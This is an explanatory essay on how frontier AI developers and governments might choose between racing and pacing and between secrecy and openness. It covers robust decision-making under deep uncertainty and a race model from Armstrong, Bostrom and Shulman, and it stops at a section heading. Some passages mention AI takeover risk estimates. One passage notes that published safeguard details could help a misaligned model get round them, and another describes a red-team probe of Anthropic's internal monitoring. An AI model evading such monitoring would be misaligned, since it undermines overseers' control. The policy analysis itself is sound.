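# Choosing between secrecy and speed in frontier AI development under deep uncertainty

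## What developers and governments have to decide

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each must decide how fast to advance and how much of its work to reveal, and governments must decide which of those choices to permit, require or prevent. Developers already use their own systems to write code and run experiments. If those systems come to do most of the research, progress could speed up just as the systems become harder to control. Experts disagree about how likely that is, how long the first developer to reach that point would stay ahead, and whether anyone could control the resulting systems.

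### Speed and secrecy

Speed and secrecy are separate choices, though arguments about AI tend to assume that reckless developers work in secret and cautious ones publish. A developer is racing when it advances capability as fast as its resources allow, and pacing when it deliberately goes slower than it could so that safety work can catch up. It can do either in public or in private.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is the obvious example of choosing both speed and secrecy. On its website, the company promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that SSI had nothing ready to sell and that outsiders knew little about it beyond its aim. A year and a half later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still described its product as "mysterious".

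The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, recommends something close to slow and open development in its Plan A. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

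A fast and open developer would train as hard as its chips permit and publish each discovery on the day it made it. Companies that let anyone download their models go part of the way. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models full openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. Gan concedes that real releases fall short of this because they come late and laboratories hold some research back. In the model, full openness slows development because no laboratory can get ahead by speeding up, so each one settles for the slower pace that a common rule would have set. A developer can therefore choose its speed and its secrecy separately, but its choice about secrecy changes its incentives to move fast.

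A company can be both slow and secret. For example, it might find its newest internal model alarming and stop training anything stronger for six months while its safety staff work on the problem. If it tells nobody, its rivals will never learn that there was a reason to slow down.

### What a developer can hide

Developers can be open about some things and closed about others, as in Plan A's exception for model weights. Developers have at least four kinds of secrets to keep.

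| What the developer hides | What that covers | From whom, mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Algorithms, training recipes, experimental results | Rivals at home and abroad, and therefore the public, since rivals read what the public reads |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model, with which a thief could run it | Rivals, foreign governments and criminals |
| An internal model | Its existence, its capabilities, or the work it does inside the company | Rivals, governments and the public alike |
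| Safety findings | Failed tests, incidents, weak points in safeguards | Governments and the public, and anyone who might exploit the weak points |

A developer's methods can leak even when its model weights stay secure. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Protecting weights is mostly a computer security problem, and the research organisation RAND published a five-level scale for it in 2024. Level 1 is enough to deter hobbyists, while level 5 should withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Google said its Gemini 2.5 model met level 2.

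Internal models raise a different difficulty because outsiders may not know they exist. Unlike a public release, internal use produces no publicly observable signals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep such a model internal, since a system that speeds up their own research would do the same for any competitor that bought access to it. But a company can withhold a model without hiding it, as Anthropic showed when it published test results for Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it.

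A company can have both good and bad reasons for keeping safety findings secret. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) grant that a detailed account of a company's safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) get round them. They also note that a company might prefer not to admit how little human oversight its models get.

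A developer can hide its methods from rivals and still show inspectors what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. Developers already do some of this. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers versions of their safety filters that the public never saw.

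Developers cannot always disclose risks without affecting competition. Inspectors who see enough to judge a model's dangers may also see things a rival would pay for. If a summary reveals that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel they have to follow, even though no method has leaked.

### What a government can do about it

The least restrictive option is to leave developers alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, comes close to leaving them alone on speed. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan observes, it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

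A government can also require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to describe how they have used each model, including to develop other models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose.

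Tightening security means helping or forcing developers to keep secrets. AI Frontiers suggests sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks as sophisticated as a hostile state's, and perhaps requiring security clearances for key staff. Tighter security reduces speed, since a laboratory that cuts its networks off from the outside world will probably work more slowly.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four limits on speed: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, and a cap on the risk each company may run per month. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that limits take effect only once automated research crosses a threshold set in advance.

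Finally, a government could run development itself. It would then choose both the speed and the secrecy, and some other body would have to take over its role as outside inspector.

### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers a million drivers faces ordinary risk. It does not know which of them will crash this year, but it has a good idea of how many will. It has long records and a model that has worked before, and everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better, so it can set a price and accept the result.

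RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes how a system works, what probabilities to use in that model, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these conditions is enough, and frontier AI meets all three.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The disagreement is therefore not mainly due to some people being better informed. They add that even a shared forecast would not settle what to do, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

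Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best action for it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong under deep uncertainty. The parties may fail to agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they may agree on one and adopt a plan that fails when the forecast proves wrong. Probabilities can still be useful, but a strategy that is right only if one contested probability is right is unreliable, so decision-makers need another way to compare their options.

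### Three things nobody knows

The first is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing top human experts in nearly every field. Some researchers expect this to take months, with each system quickly helping to build a better one. Others expect years of visible, gradual improvement, or think that shortages of hardware, data or ideas will hold progress back however good AI systems become at research. Takeoff speed determines how much a month's lead or delay matters. If most of the gain comes in the last few weeks, a small lead in time may give a developer a large lead in capability, and a regulator that needs six months to respond will respond too late.

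Diffusion is the spread of a leading developer's knowledge to others through publication, imitation, staff moves, leaks or theft. (Sarma and colleagues use the word for the adoption of AI across the economy.) *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a rival's progress into its own research and what it picks up from the leader. In that model, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so a rival gains less from it as the gap narrows and must close the rest mostly through its own research. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Secrecy can give the leader a long lead if diffusion is slow, and the leader could use some of that time for safety work, but if diffusion is fast, secrecy has the same drawbacks and little benefit.

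How useful extra time is depends on controllability, which is how far safety work can keep a more capable system acting as its developers intend. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research adds. If it adds a lot, a short delay removes much of the danger, but if it adds little, a government could hold development back for years and still face a system that nobody can control. By then, a less careful rival may have built one too.

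### How monthly risks add up

Many proposals state danger as a risk per month, and such figures are easy to misread. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe strikes in a given month if it has not struck already. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

At 1 percent a month for a year, the total hazard H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only to the futures that survived the earlier months. This difference is negligible when H is small but matters when H is large. An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent, halving H lowers it only to 50 percent, and doubling H raises it to 94 percent.

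Hazards add across companies as well as across months. The AI Futures Project gives 1 percent per company per month as an example of a cap, assuming three frontier companies. If all three ran at the cap for 18 months, H would be 0.54 and the probability would be about 42 percent. Over 30 months, the probability would be about 59 percent. A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total unless something also limits how long the danger lasts or lowers the rate over time.

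This is why slowing down is not automatically safer. Gan separates the danger of running a powerful system, which builds up for as long as it is in use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step forward. A pause stops the second danger but not the first. It reduces the total only if safety research lowers the remaining hazard by more than the extra months add to it, which depends on controllability.

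The arithmetic is also only as reliable as the rate that goes into it. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" as the risk of AI takeover in an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The group said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's papers use the figure as the upper end of a range and also work through a case of 25 percent. At 25 percent, H is 0.29, about a fifth of the hazard at 75 percent, and governments have no existing measurement to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

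## How robust decision-making compares strategies

A decision-maker who cannot tell whether a fast takeoff carries a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe can still work out how each strategy would do under either figure. Doing this for many possible futures produces a table of results, with a row for each strategy and a column for each future. One strategy is rarely best in every future, so the decision-maker needs a rule for judging each strategy by its whole row of results. Several rules exist, and they can rank the strategies differently.

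### Five criteria

Let L(s, f) be the loss from strategy s in future f. The loss can be anything the decision-maker wants to reduce, such as financial costs, deaths or the probability of a catastrophe.

The standard rule in decision theory is expected value. It multiplies the loss in each future by the probability of that future, p(f), and adds up the products:

expected loss of s = Σ p(f) × L(s, f).

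The best strategy is the one with the lowest expected loss. This rule requires a probability for every future. Analysts who have no probabilities sometimes treat all the futures as equally likely, which makes the expected loss a plain average.

The worst-case rule compares strategies only by their largest loss in any future, and picks the one whose largest loss is smallest. Economists call it maximin because, when outcomes are counted as gains, it maximises the minimum gain. It needs no probabilities, but one very bad future can decide the result, however unlikely that future is.

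Minimax regret starts with a comparison inside each future. The regret of a strategy is its loss minus the loss of the best available strategy in the same future:

regret of s in f = L(s, f) − (smallest loss of any available strategy in f).

Each strategy's score is its largest regret across all the futures considered, and the lowest score is best. If a strategy does terribly in one future but every alternative does just as terribly, its regret in that future is zero.

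Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst outcomes that make up a given share of the probability, such as 10 percent. At 100 percent it equals the expected loss, and as the share shrinks it approaches the worst-case loss. It needs probabilities too, and the analyst must decide what share to use.

Robust satisficing means choosing the strategy that meets a "good enough" standard in the most futures. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, used "satisficing" for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as a replacement for maximising expected utility (utility is the value the decision-maker puts on outcomes) when probabilities are poorly known. They warn that trying to maximise utility in those conditions "may be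 self-deceptive".

### Two strategies in ten futures

Suppose a government must choose between strategies A and B, and its analysts have described ten futures. A carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in all ten. B carries a 1 percent chance in nine futures and a 91 percent chance in the tenth. B might depend on one assumption that is false only in the tenth future.

| Criterion | A | B | Better strategy |
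|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, if all ten futures are equally likely | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| Worst case | 10% | 91% | A |
| Largest regret | 9 points | 81 points | A |
| Average loss in the worst fifth of futures | 10% | 46% | A |
| Futures with a risk below 5 percent | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | B |

The regrets come from comparing the two strategies in each future. In each of the first nine futures, A's risk is 9 points higher than B's, while in the tenth, B's is 81 points higher than A's.

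B's average loss in the tail depends a good deal on how many futures the tail includes. It is 91 percent in the single worst future, 46 percent across the worst two and 19 percent across the worst five. It falls to A's 10 percent only when the tail includes all ten futures.

B's win on the last line depends on the standard. If the government accepted a risk of up to 10 percent, A would pass in all ten futures and B in nine, so A would win.

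If the ten futures are equally likely, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10 percent under either strategy, and somebody who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe should be indifferent between them. But only B's figure depends on that assumption. If the tenth future has probability p, B's overall risk is 1 + 90p percent, which is 5.5 percent if p is 5 percent and 28 percent if p is 30 percent. Comparing only the averages hides B's 91 percent risk in the tenth future and how much B's overall risk depends on a probability that nobody knows.

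"Robust" can therefore describe either strategy. A is robust because it never does very badly, and B because it does well almost everywhere.

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) explain such disagreements by breaking each criterion into three operations. The analyst first decides whether to keep the raw results, convert them into regrets or convert them into passes and fails. The analyst then chooses which futures to use, such as the worst one or all of them, and combines the remaining values into one number, often by taking the mean. Criteria that concentrate more on the extreme futures are more risk-averse. In the ten-futures example, B gets ahead when the analyst converts results into passes and fails, because a 91 percent risk and a 10 percent risk then count as the same failure.

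The criteria do not always conflict. McPhail and colleagues review several earlier comparisons. In one, from 2007, an expected-value rule, a precautionary rule and a regret-based rule gave similar results. In another, from 2015, the winning option could depend on which of two regret measures and two satisficing measures was used, although the two regret measures tended to agree. *How robust is a robust policy?* tried five measures on a policy for the European energy system and recommends using more than one. It found measures that report the average and the spread separately especially useful, because they show how much average performance a policy gives up for steadier results.

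### The RDM procedure

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000. RDM is a procedure for examining and improving strategies, and its users can apply any of the criteria above. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backward. RDM starts with a plan rather than a forecast, and looks for the futures in which the plan would fail.

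The first step is to frame the decision with the people who will make it and those it affects. They agree on their goals, options, uncertainties and what would count as failure, but they do not have to agree on how likely anything is. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that expert predictions under deep uncertainty often undermine trust and make good decisions harder. Starting without predictions lets people work on the same analysis even if they disagree about the future.

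Analysts then generate many futures by building a computer model that turns assumptions into consequences and varying the assumptions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early RDM study of whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. The analysts used data and economic theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones. They then concentrated on the five quantities that mattered most to the decision.

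The third step is to run every strategy in every future and store the results. Each run gives the consequence of one strategy under one set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

Analysts then look for the conditions under which each strategy fails, a step called scenario discovery. They use statistical algorithms to search the stored results for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The description might be "the plan fails when demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and the new plant opens late". A longer list of conditions would fit the failures more closely but be harder to use, so analysts give up some accuracy to keep the description short.

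The planners then try to repair the strategy. They can, for example, add signposts, which are trends or events to watch for, and contingent actions, which the planners commit to taking if a signpost appears. Then they run the repaired strategy through the futures again. It may fail in futures where it had worked before, or the planners may find options or goals that nobody had considered. They repeat the process until they are satisfied or further work is no longer worth the effort.

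The ten-futures example shows how much a signpost can improve strategy B. Scenario discovery would identify whatever sets the tenth future apart. Suppose this feature gives an early warning, and a government following B can switch to A when it sees the warning. If the warning works nine times out of ten and gives no false alarms, the risk in the tenth future is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 91, or about 18 percent. B's average risk falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, and its largest regret falls to about 8 points, slightly below A's 9. A is still better in the worst case, with a risk of 10 percent compared with 18 percent for B.

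If the warning works only half the time, the risk in the tenth future is still about 50 percent. The calculation also assumes that the government can switch in time and without losing anything. That might be true of a problem that develops over decades, but nobody could count on it in an AI takeoff that lasted a few months.

### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it drew up a long-range plan using conventional methods. The plan would meet rising demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND researchers helped the agency test the plan with RDM two years later.

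The researchers modelled the plan's performance to 2030 in 200 cases. Each case combined assumptions about the future climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and the agency's ability to carry out its programme. The agency considered the plan to have failed if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

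Scenario discovery traced most of the failures to three conditions: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the share of it that soaked into the region's aquifers fell by 3 percent or more, and climate change reduced water imports by more than expected. The plan was in trouble only if all three happened together. This gave the agency something more specific to prepare for than a general warning about climate change.

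The researchers then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. Keeping the 2005 plan's early investments and adding these checks cut the number of high-cost cases from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to add the checks and immediately expand two programmes, for recycling water and for storing it in wet years, which left 25 high-cost cases. Making every listed improvement at once would have removed nearly all of them, but it would have been the hardest option to carry out.

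Most of the gain came from deciding in advance when and how to revise the plan. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also helped the agency win agreement from its ratepayers, including some who doubted climate change. They could see that the plan would be expensive if three particular things happened, without having to accept a climate forecast.

The fall from 120 cases to 25 occurred in a model, and RAND was reporting on its own method. The study changed the agency's decisions, but whether the region will be better off depends on conditions up to 2030.

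### The case for robust satisficing

RDM's developers have often said that the method helps people understand a decision and does not make it for them. But they have also recommended robustness and satisficing as standards for choosing under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad examine that recommendation as a norm, meaning a rule about what people ought to choose.

The main alternative to robust decision-making is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommended for climate policy. But a plan that is best under one guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Somebody who gives the tenth future a 5 percent chance will choose B and expect a 5.5 percent risk. If the evidence is equally consistent with a 30 percent chance, that choice is hard to defend.

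Philosophers sometimes imagine probability assignments as members of a committee, each holding one view that fits the evidence. One well-known rule permits any option that at least one member ranks first, which gives a lone member too much power. Another compares options by the expected value that the most pessimistic member gives them, and so ignores everyone else. Under that rule, two policies that do equally badly in the most pessimistic view are equally good, even if one is far better in all the moderate views. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because it takes account of how many members support an option.

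Members should vote for every option that is good enough, not just for their favourite, because similar options can split the vote when each member names only one. The domain criterion, which the management scholar Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, has this weakness. It picks the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments, much like an ordinary election in which each voter names one candidate. If 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, the mix wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the mix, with larger and smaller subsidies, the 60 percent may split evenly, and the tax then wins with 40 percent.

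Vote splitting is an even greater problem for policy decisions than for elections, because analysts can divide options as finely as they like. They could count "pause for five months" and "pause for six months" as one candidate or two. Robust satisficing is less vulnerable to this because it works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate. A voter who accepts one version of an option will usually accept the other.

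Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. They show that approval voting has an advantage over one rival, but there are many other voting methods, and some that use no "good enough" standard may be better still. They call this the strongest obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness and satisficing.

A more practical problem for dangers as large as an AI catastrophe is that an approval ballot does not record how strongly a voter disapproves. B loses one vote out of ten for its 91 percent risk, and would lose the same vote for a 6 percent risk. Decision-makers can address this by setting two standards, for example a risk below 5 percent in most futures and no higher than 20 percent in any. A fails the first standard and B fails the second. The version of B with a reliable warning passes both, with a risk of 1 percent in nine futures and 18 percent in the tenth.

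### Which futures to include

The result on any of these criteria can change if the analysts choose different futures. If they leave out the tenth future, B wins on all five criteria. If they replace it with eleven slightly different versions, making twenty futures in total, B's average risk rises from 10 percent to about 50 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. B's worst case and largest regret stay the same. Those two criteria depend on whether an extreme future is on the list, while averages and counts also depend on how many times it appears.

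This sensitivity to the choice of scenarios also appears in real studies. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined how to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin. Designs optimised for robustness under one group of climate scenarios differed in important ways from those optimised under another. The difference matters most when decision-makers trust some scenarios more than others.

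Analysts using RDM keep looking for futures that would overturn their result. In the study of carbon taxes, the analysts finished by searching the full range of assumptions, including those they had set aside, for counterexamples to their recommendation. Analysts who find counterexamples can add them to the set of futures and revise the strategy. People who distrust the analysis can also propose futures, which is one reason to involve them from the beginning.

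Using a computer to search many possible futures is a good defence against careless or slanted selection, but a weaker one against futures that nobody has thought of, because the computer can search only the possibilities its model can represent. For instance, an analysis of AI strategies that treated every government as a single actor would miss any future in which a government's own agencies disagreed about whether to enforce a pause. RDM's developers accept this limitation and expect users to keep adding futures as they learn more.

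### How a losing option can change the winner

Regret compares each strategy with the best one available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change how the others rank. Suppose there are only two futures. The percentages are again the chance of catastrophe.

| Strategy | First future | Second future | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 40% | 15 points | 35 points |
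| D | 30% | 25% | 20 points | 20 points |
| E | 60% | 5% | Not available | 50 points |

When C and D are the only options, C ranks first because its maximum regret is smaller. Adding E lowers the best achievable risk in the second future from 25 percent to 5 percent, which raises C's regret there enough that D ranks first. Adding E therefore reverses the order of C and D, even though E ranks last.

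RDM's developers use regret because decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives they rejected. E is relevant to that comparison because it shows that a very low risk was possible in the second future. But Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection against irrelevant options matters much more. RDM studies often combine satisficing with regret by counting the futures in which a strategy's regret is small, and those counts can also change when an irrelevant option is added. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, such as a risk below 5 percent, because whether an option meets it does not depend on the other options.

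Their second argument for a fixed standard seems stronger. If every available strategy leads to a 95 percent chance of catastrophe in some future, every strategy has zero regret there, so minimax regret does not identify that future as a problem. People would still call the outcome a catastrophe even if it had been unavoidable. For AI, this could be a future in which nobody can control advanced systems, and decision-makers would want the analysis to show it clearly so that they could look for new options.

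The objection does not affect every comparison. In the ten-futures example, no additional strategy could make B better than A on regret. A's risk never exceeds 10 percent, so its regret never exceeds 10 points, while B's regret in the tenth future is at least 81 points. Analysts can test whether a regret ranking is fragile by removing the losing options one at a time and checking whether the winner changes.

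### Whether counting futures assumes probabilities

Robust satisficing is meant to help people who have no trustworthy probabilities. But saying that B is acceptable in nine futures out of ten gives each future the same weight, which is much like giving them equal probabilities. The share of acceptable futures equals the expected value when all the futures are equally likely, a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0. On that scale, B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.

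An analyst might try to avoid this by counting probability assignments instead of futures, and saying that a strategy is acceptable under most of the assignments that the evidence allows. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that anyone who puts probabilities on probabilities ends up with a single probability, which is what they said they did not have. For example, if you are half confident that the tenth future has a 5 percent chance and half confident that it has a 25 percent chance, your probability for that future is the average, 15 percent.

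Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Savage's argument works only if one of the assignments is correct and you are unsure which. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague opinion, which the whole set of assignments represents. On this view, no single assignment is the correct one, so the share of the set that supports a strategy does not measure how likely the strategy is to be right.

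Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this reply will persuade people, because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists but we haven't found it. The reply also doesn't help defend the more common practice of counting futures, since exactly one of the futures will happen. They think the objection is harder to escape in that case.

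The objection is probably correct when analysts use counts to declare a winner. RDM can avoid much of the difficulty by using probabilities at a different step. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what people would have to believe to choose one option over another. The choice between A and B depends on whether they think the tenth future is more or less likely than 10 percent. Decision-makers still have to judge a probability, but only one, and everybody can see what depends on it.

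RAND used this approach in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Its researchers ran a model on thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had both concluded that the guarantee would be expensive, assuming that Congress would pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of payment, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. The researchers could show that the case against it depended on an assumption many people found unrealistic, without having to predict what a future Congress would do.

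### RDM as a practical method

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* explains why someone who believes in expected value might still use RDM. It separates the question of which choice is best from that of how an organisation should choose. A person can think that the best choice is always the one with the highest expected value and still doubt that calculating expected values is a good way to find it. Under deep uncertainty, a full probabilistic model is extremely expensive to build, and reputable consultants often refuse to produce one because they cannot make it reliable. Extra detail can even make predictions worse, because when there is little data, a complicated model may fit chance patterns in the data.

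On this view, RDM is a heuristic, a practical method that ignores some information to reach good decisions with reasonable effort. It suits governments and large companies because they decide in groups, have the staff to run complex models and face choices important enough to justify the work. The paper also answers the complaint that RDM contains nothing new because minimax regret and Starr's domain criterion are both more than half a century old. RDM mostly adds the steps before the final choice, such as building the model, finding new options and deciding when to stop.

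This defence makes RDM easier to accept, but it also creates a need for evidence that RDM works, which for a practical method usually means good results. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM is too recent for anyone to have seen how long-range decisions made with it turned out, and that existing evaluations mostly examine how people use the tools and what they think of them. A government that used RDM to choose an AI strategy would therefore be relying on the arguments for the method rather than on a track record.

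## The case for building and guarding a secret lead

Analysts need a statement of a strategy that its supporters would accept before they can look for the futures in which it fails. The best-known argument for a secret lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well ahead of China, and in *Lock Down the Labs* that they will lose their lead unless American laboratories learn to keep secrets.

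### The argument

Aschenbrenner claims that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain an enormous military advantage. He compares it to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He expects automated scientists to make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

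It then matters who gets there first. A dictator with an obedient robot army would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings, and might stay in power permanently. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they let people disagree and correct mistakes, though he does not claim that they know the right values. A company can make a similar argument for itself on the grounds that it is a careful developer. Safe Superintelligence's choice of both speed and secrecy makes most sense if its founders expect to be more careful than whoever would otherwise come first.

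Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. America's main advantage would then be its research methods, which he thinks are worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. China could erase that advantage by stealing the methods, and if it stole a model that could automate AI research, it could begin its own rapid takeoff. He accepts that strict security slows research, but argues that a country is better off moving at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its lead than moving at full speed and losing every secret. A single laboratory may disagree, because a 10 percent slowdown could put it behind its American competitors. The argument assumes that secrets last long enough to matter, which depends on how quickly they spread.

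Finally, the leader can use its lead for safety work. Suppose it wants to pause development for six months while its rival continues at the same pace. With a 24-month lead, it would still be 18 months ahead when it resumed, but with a two-month lead, it would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner concludes that a government with only a two-month lead would almost certainly not pause.

### Two uses for a lead

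People who want the United States to win disagree about what it should do once it is ahead. Aschenbrenner would give up part of the lead, either by delaying at a critical moment or by moving a large share of computing power to safety research. The United States would then use its position to get other countries to accept safety rules, much as it once offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build bombs. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wanted democracies to have "robust military superiority" and to share AI's benefits with countries that supported them.

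Others treat winning as the goal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this as letting the wish to beat rivals drive a country's decisions about AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The paper's examples include the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes similar, more recent statements. President Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

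Even people who worry about safety have reasons to keep racing. Safety researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so a general slowdown could delay safety work too. Faster progress would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner. These are arguments against stopping altogether, but not against giving safety researchers more of the leader's computing power.

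Both groups do the same things until it is time to slow down, so a rival cannot tell from outside whether the leader plans to stop.

### A model of the race

Whether a leader can be careful without being overtaken depends on its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team can go faster by neglecting safety.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

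A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

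s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway. Races are dangerous when every team is weak, because even the winner will have taken large risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these are equal, at

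s = Δ / e.

This formula supports Aschenbrenner's last premise. At maximum enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one with an advantage of 0.8 chooses 0.8. Both leaders use their whole advantage for safety out of self-interest, because a disaster would hurt them too.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
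|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they then have less reason to take risks. Learning about rivals can increase the danger, as in the third row, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. But in the second row, where enmity is lower and differences in capability are small, sharing this information reduces the risk. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the third row rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

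### When hiding capabilities reduces the risk

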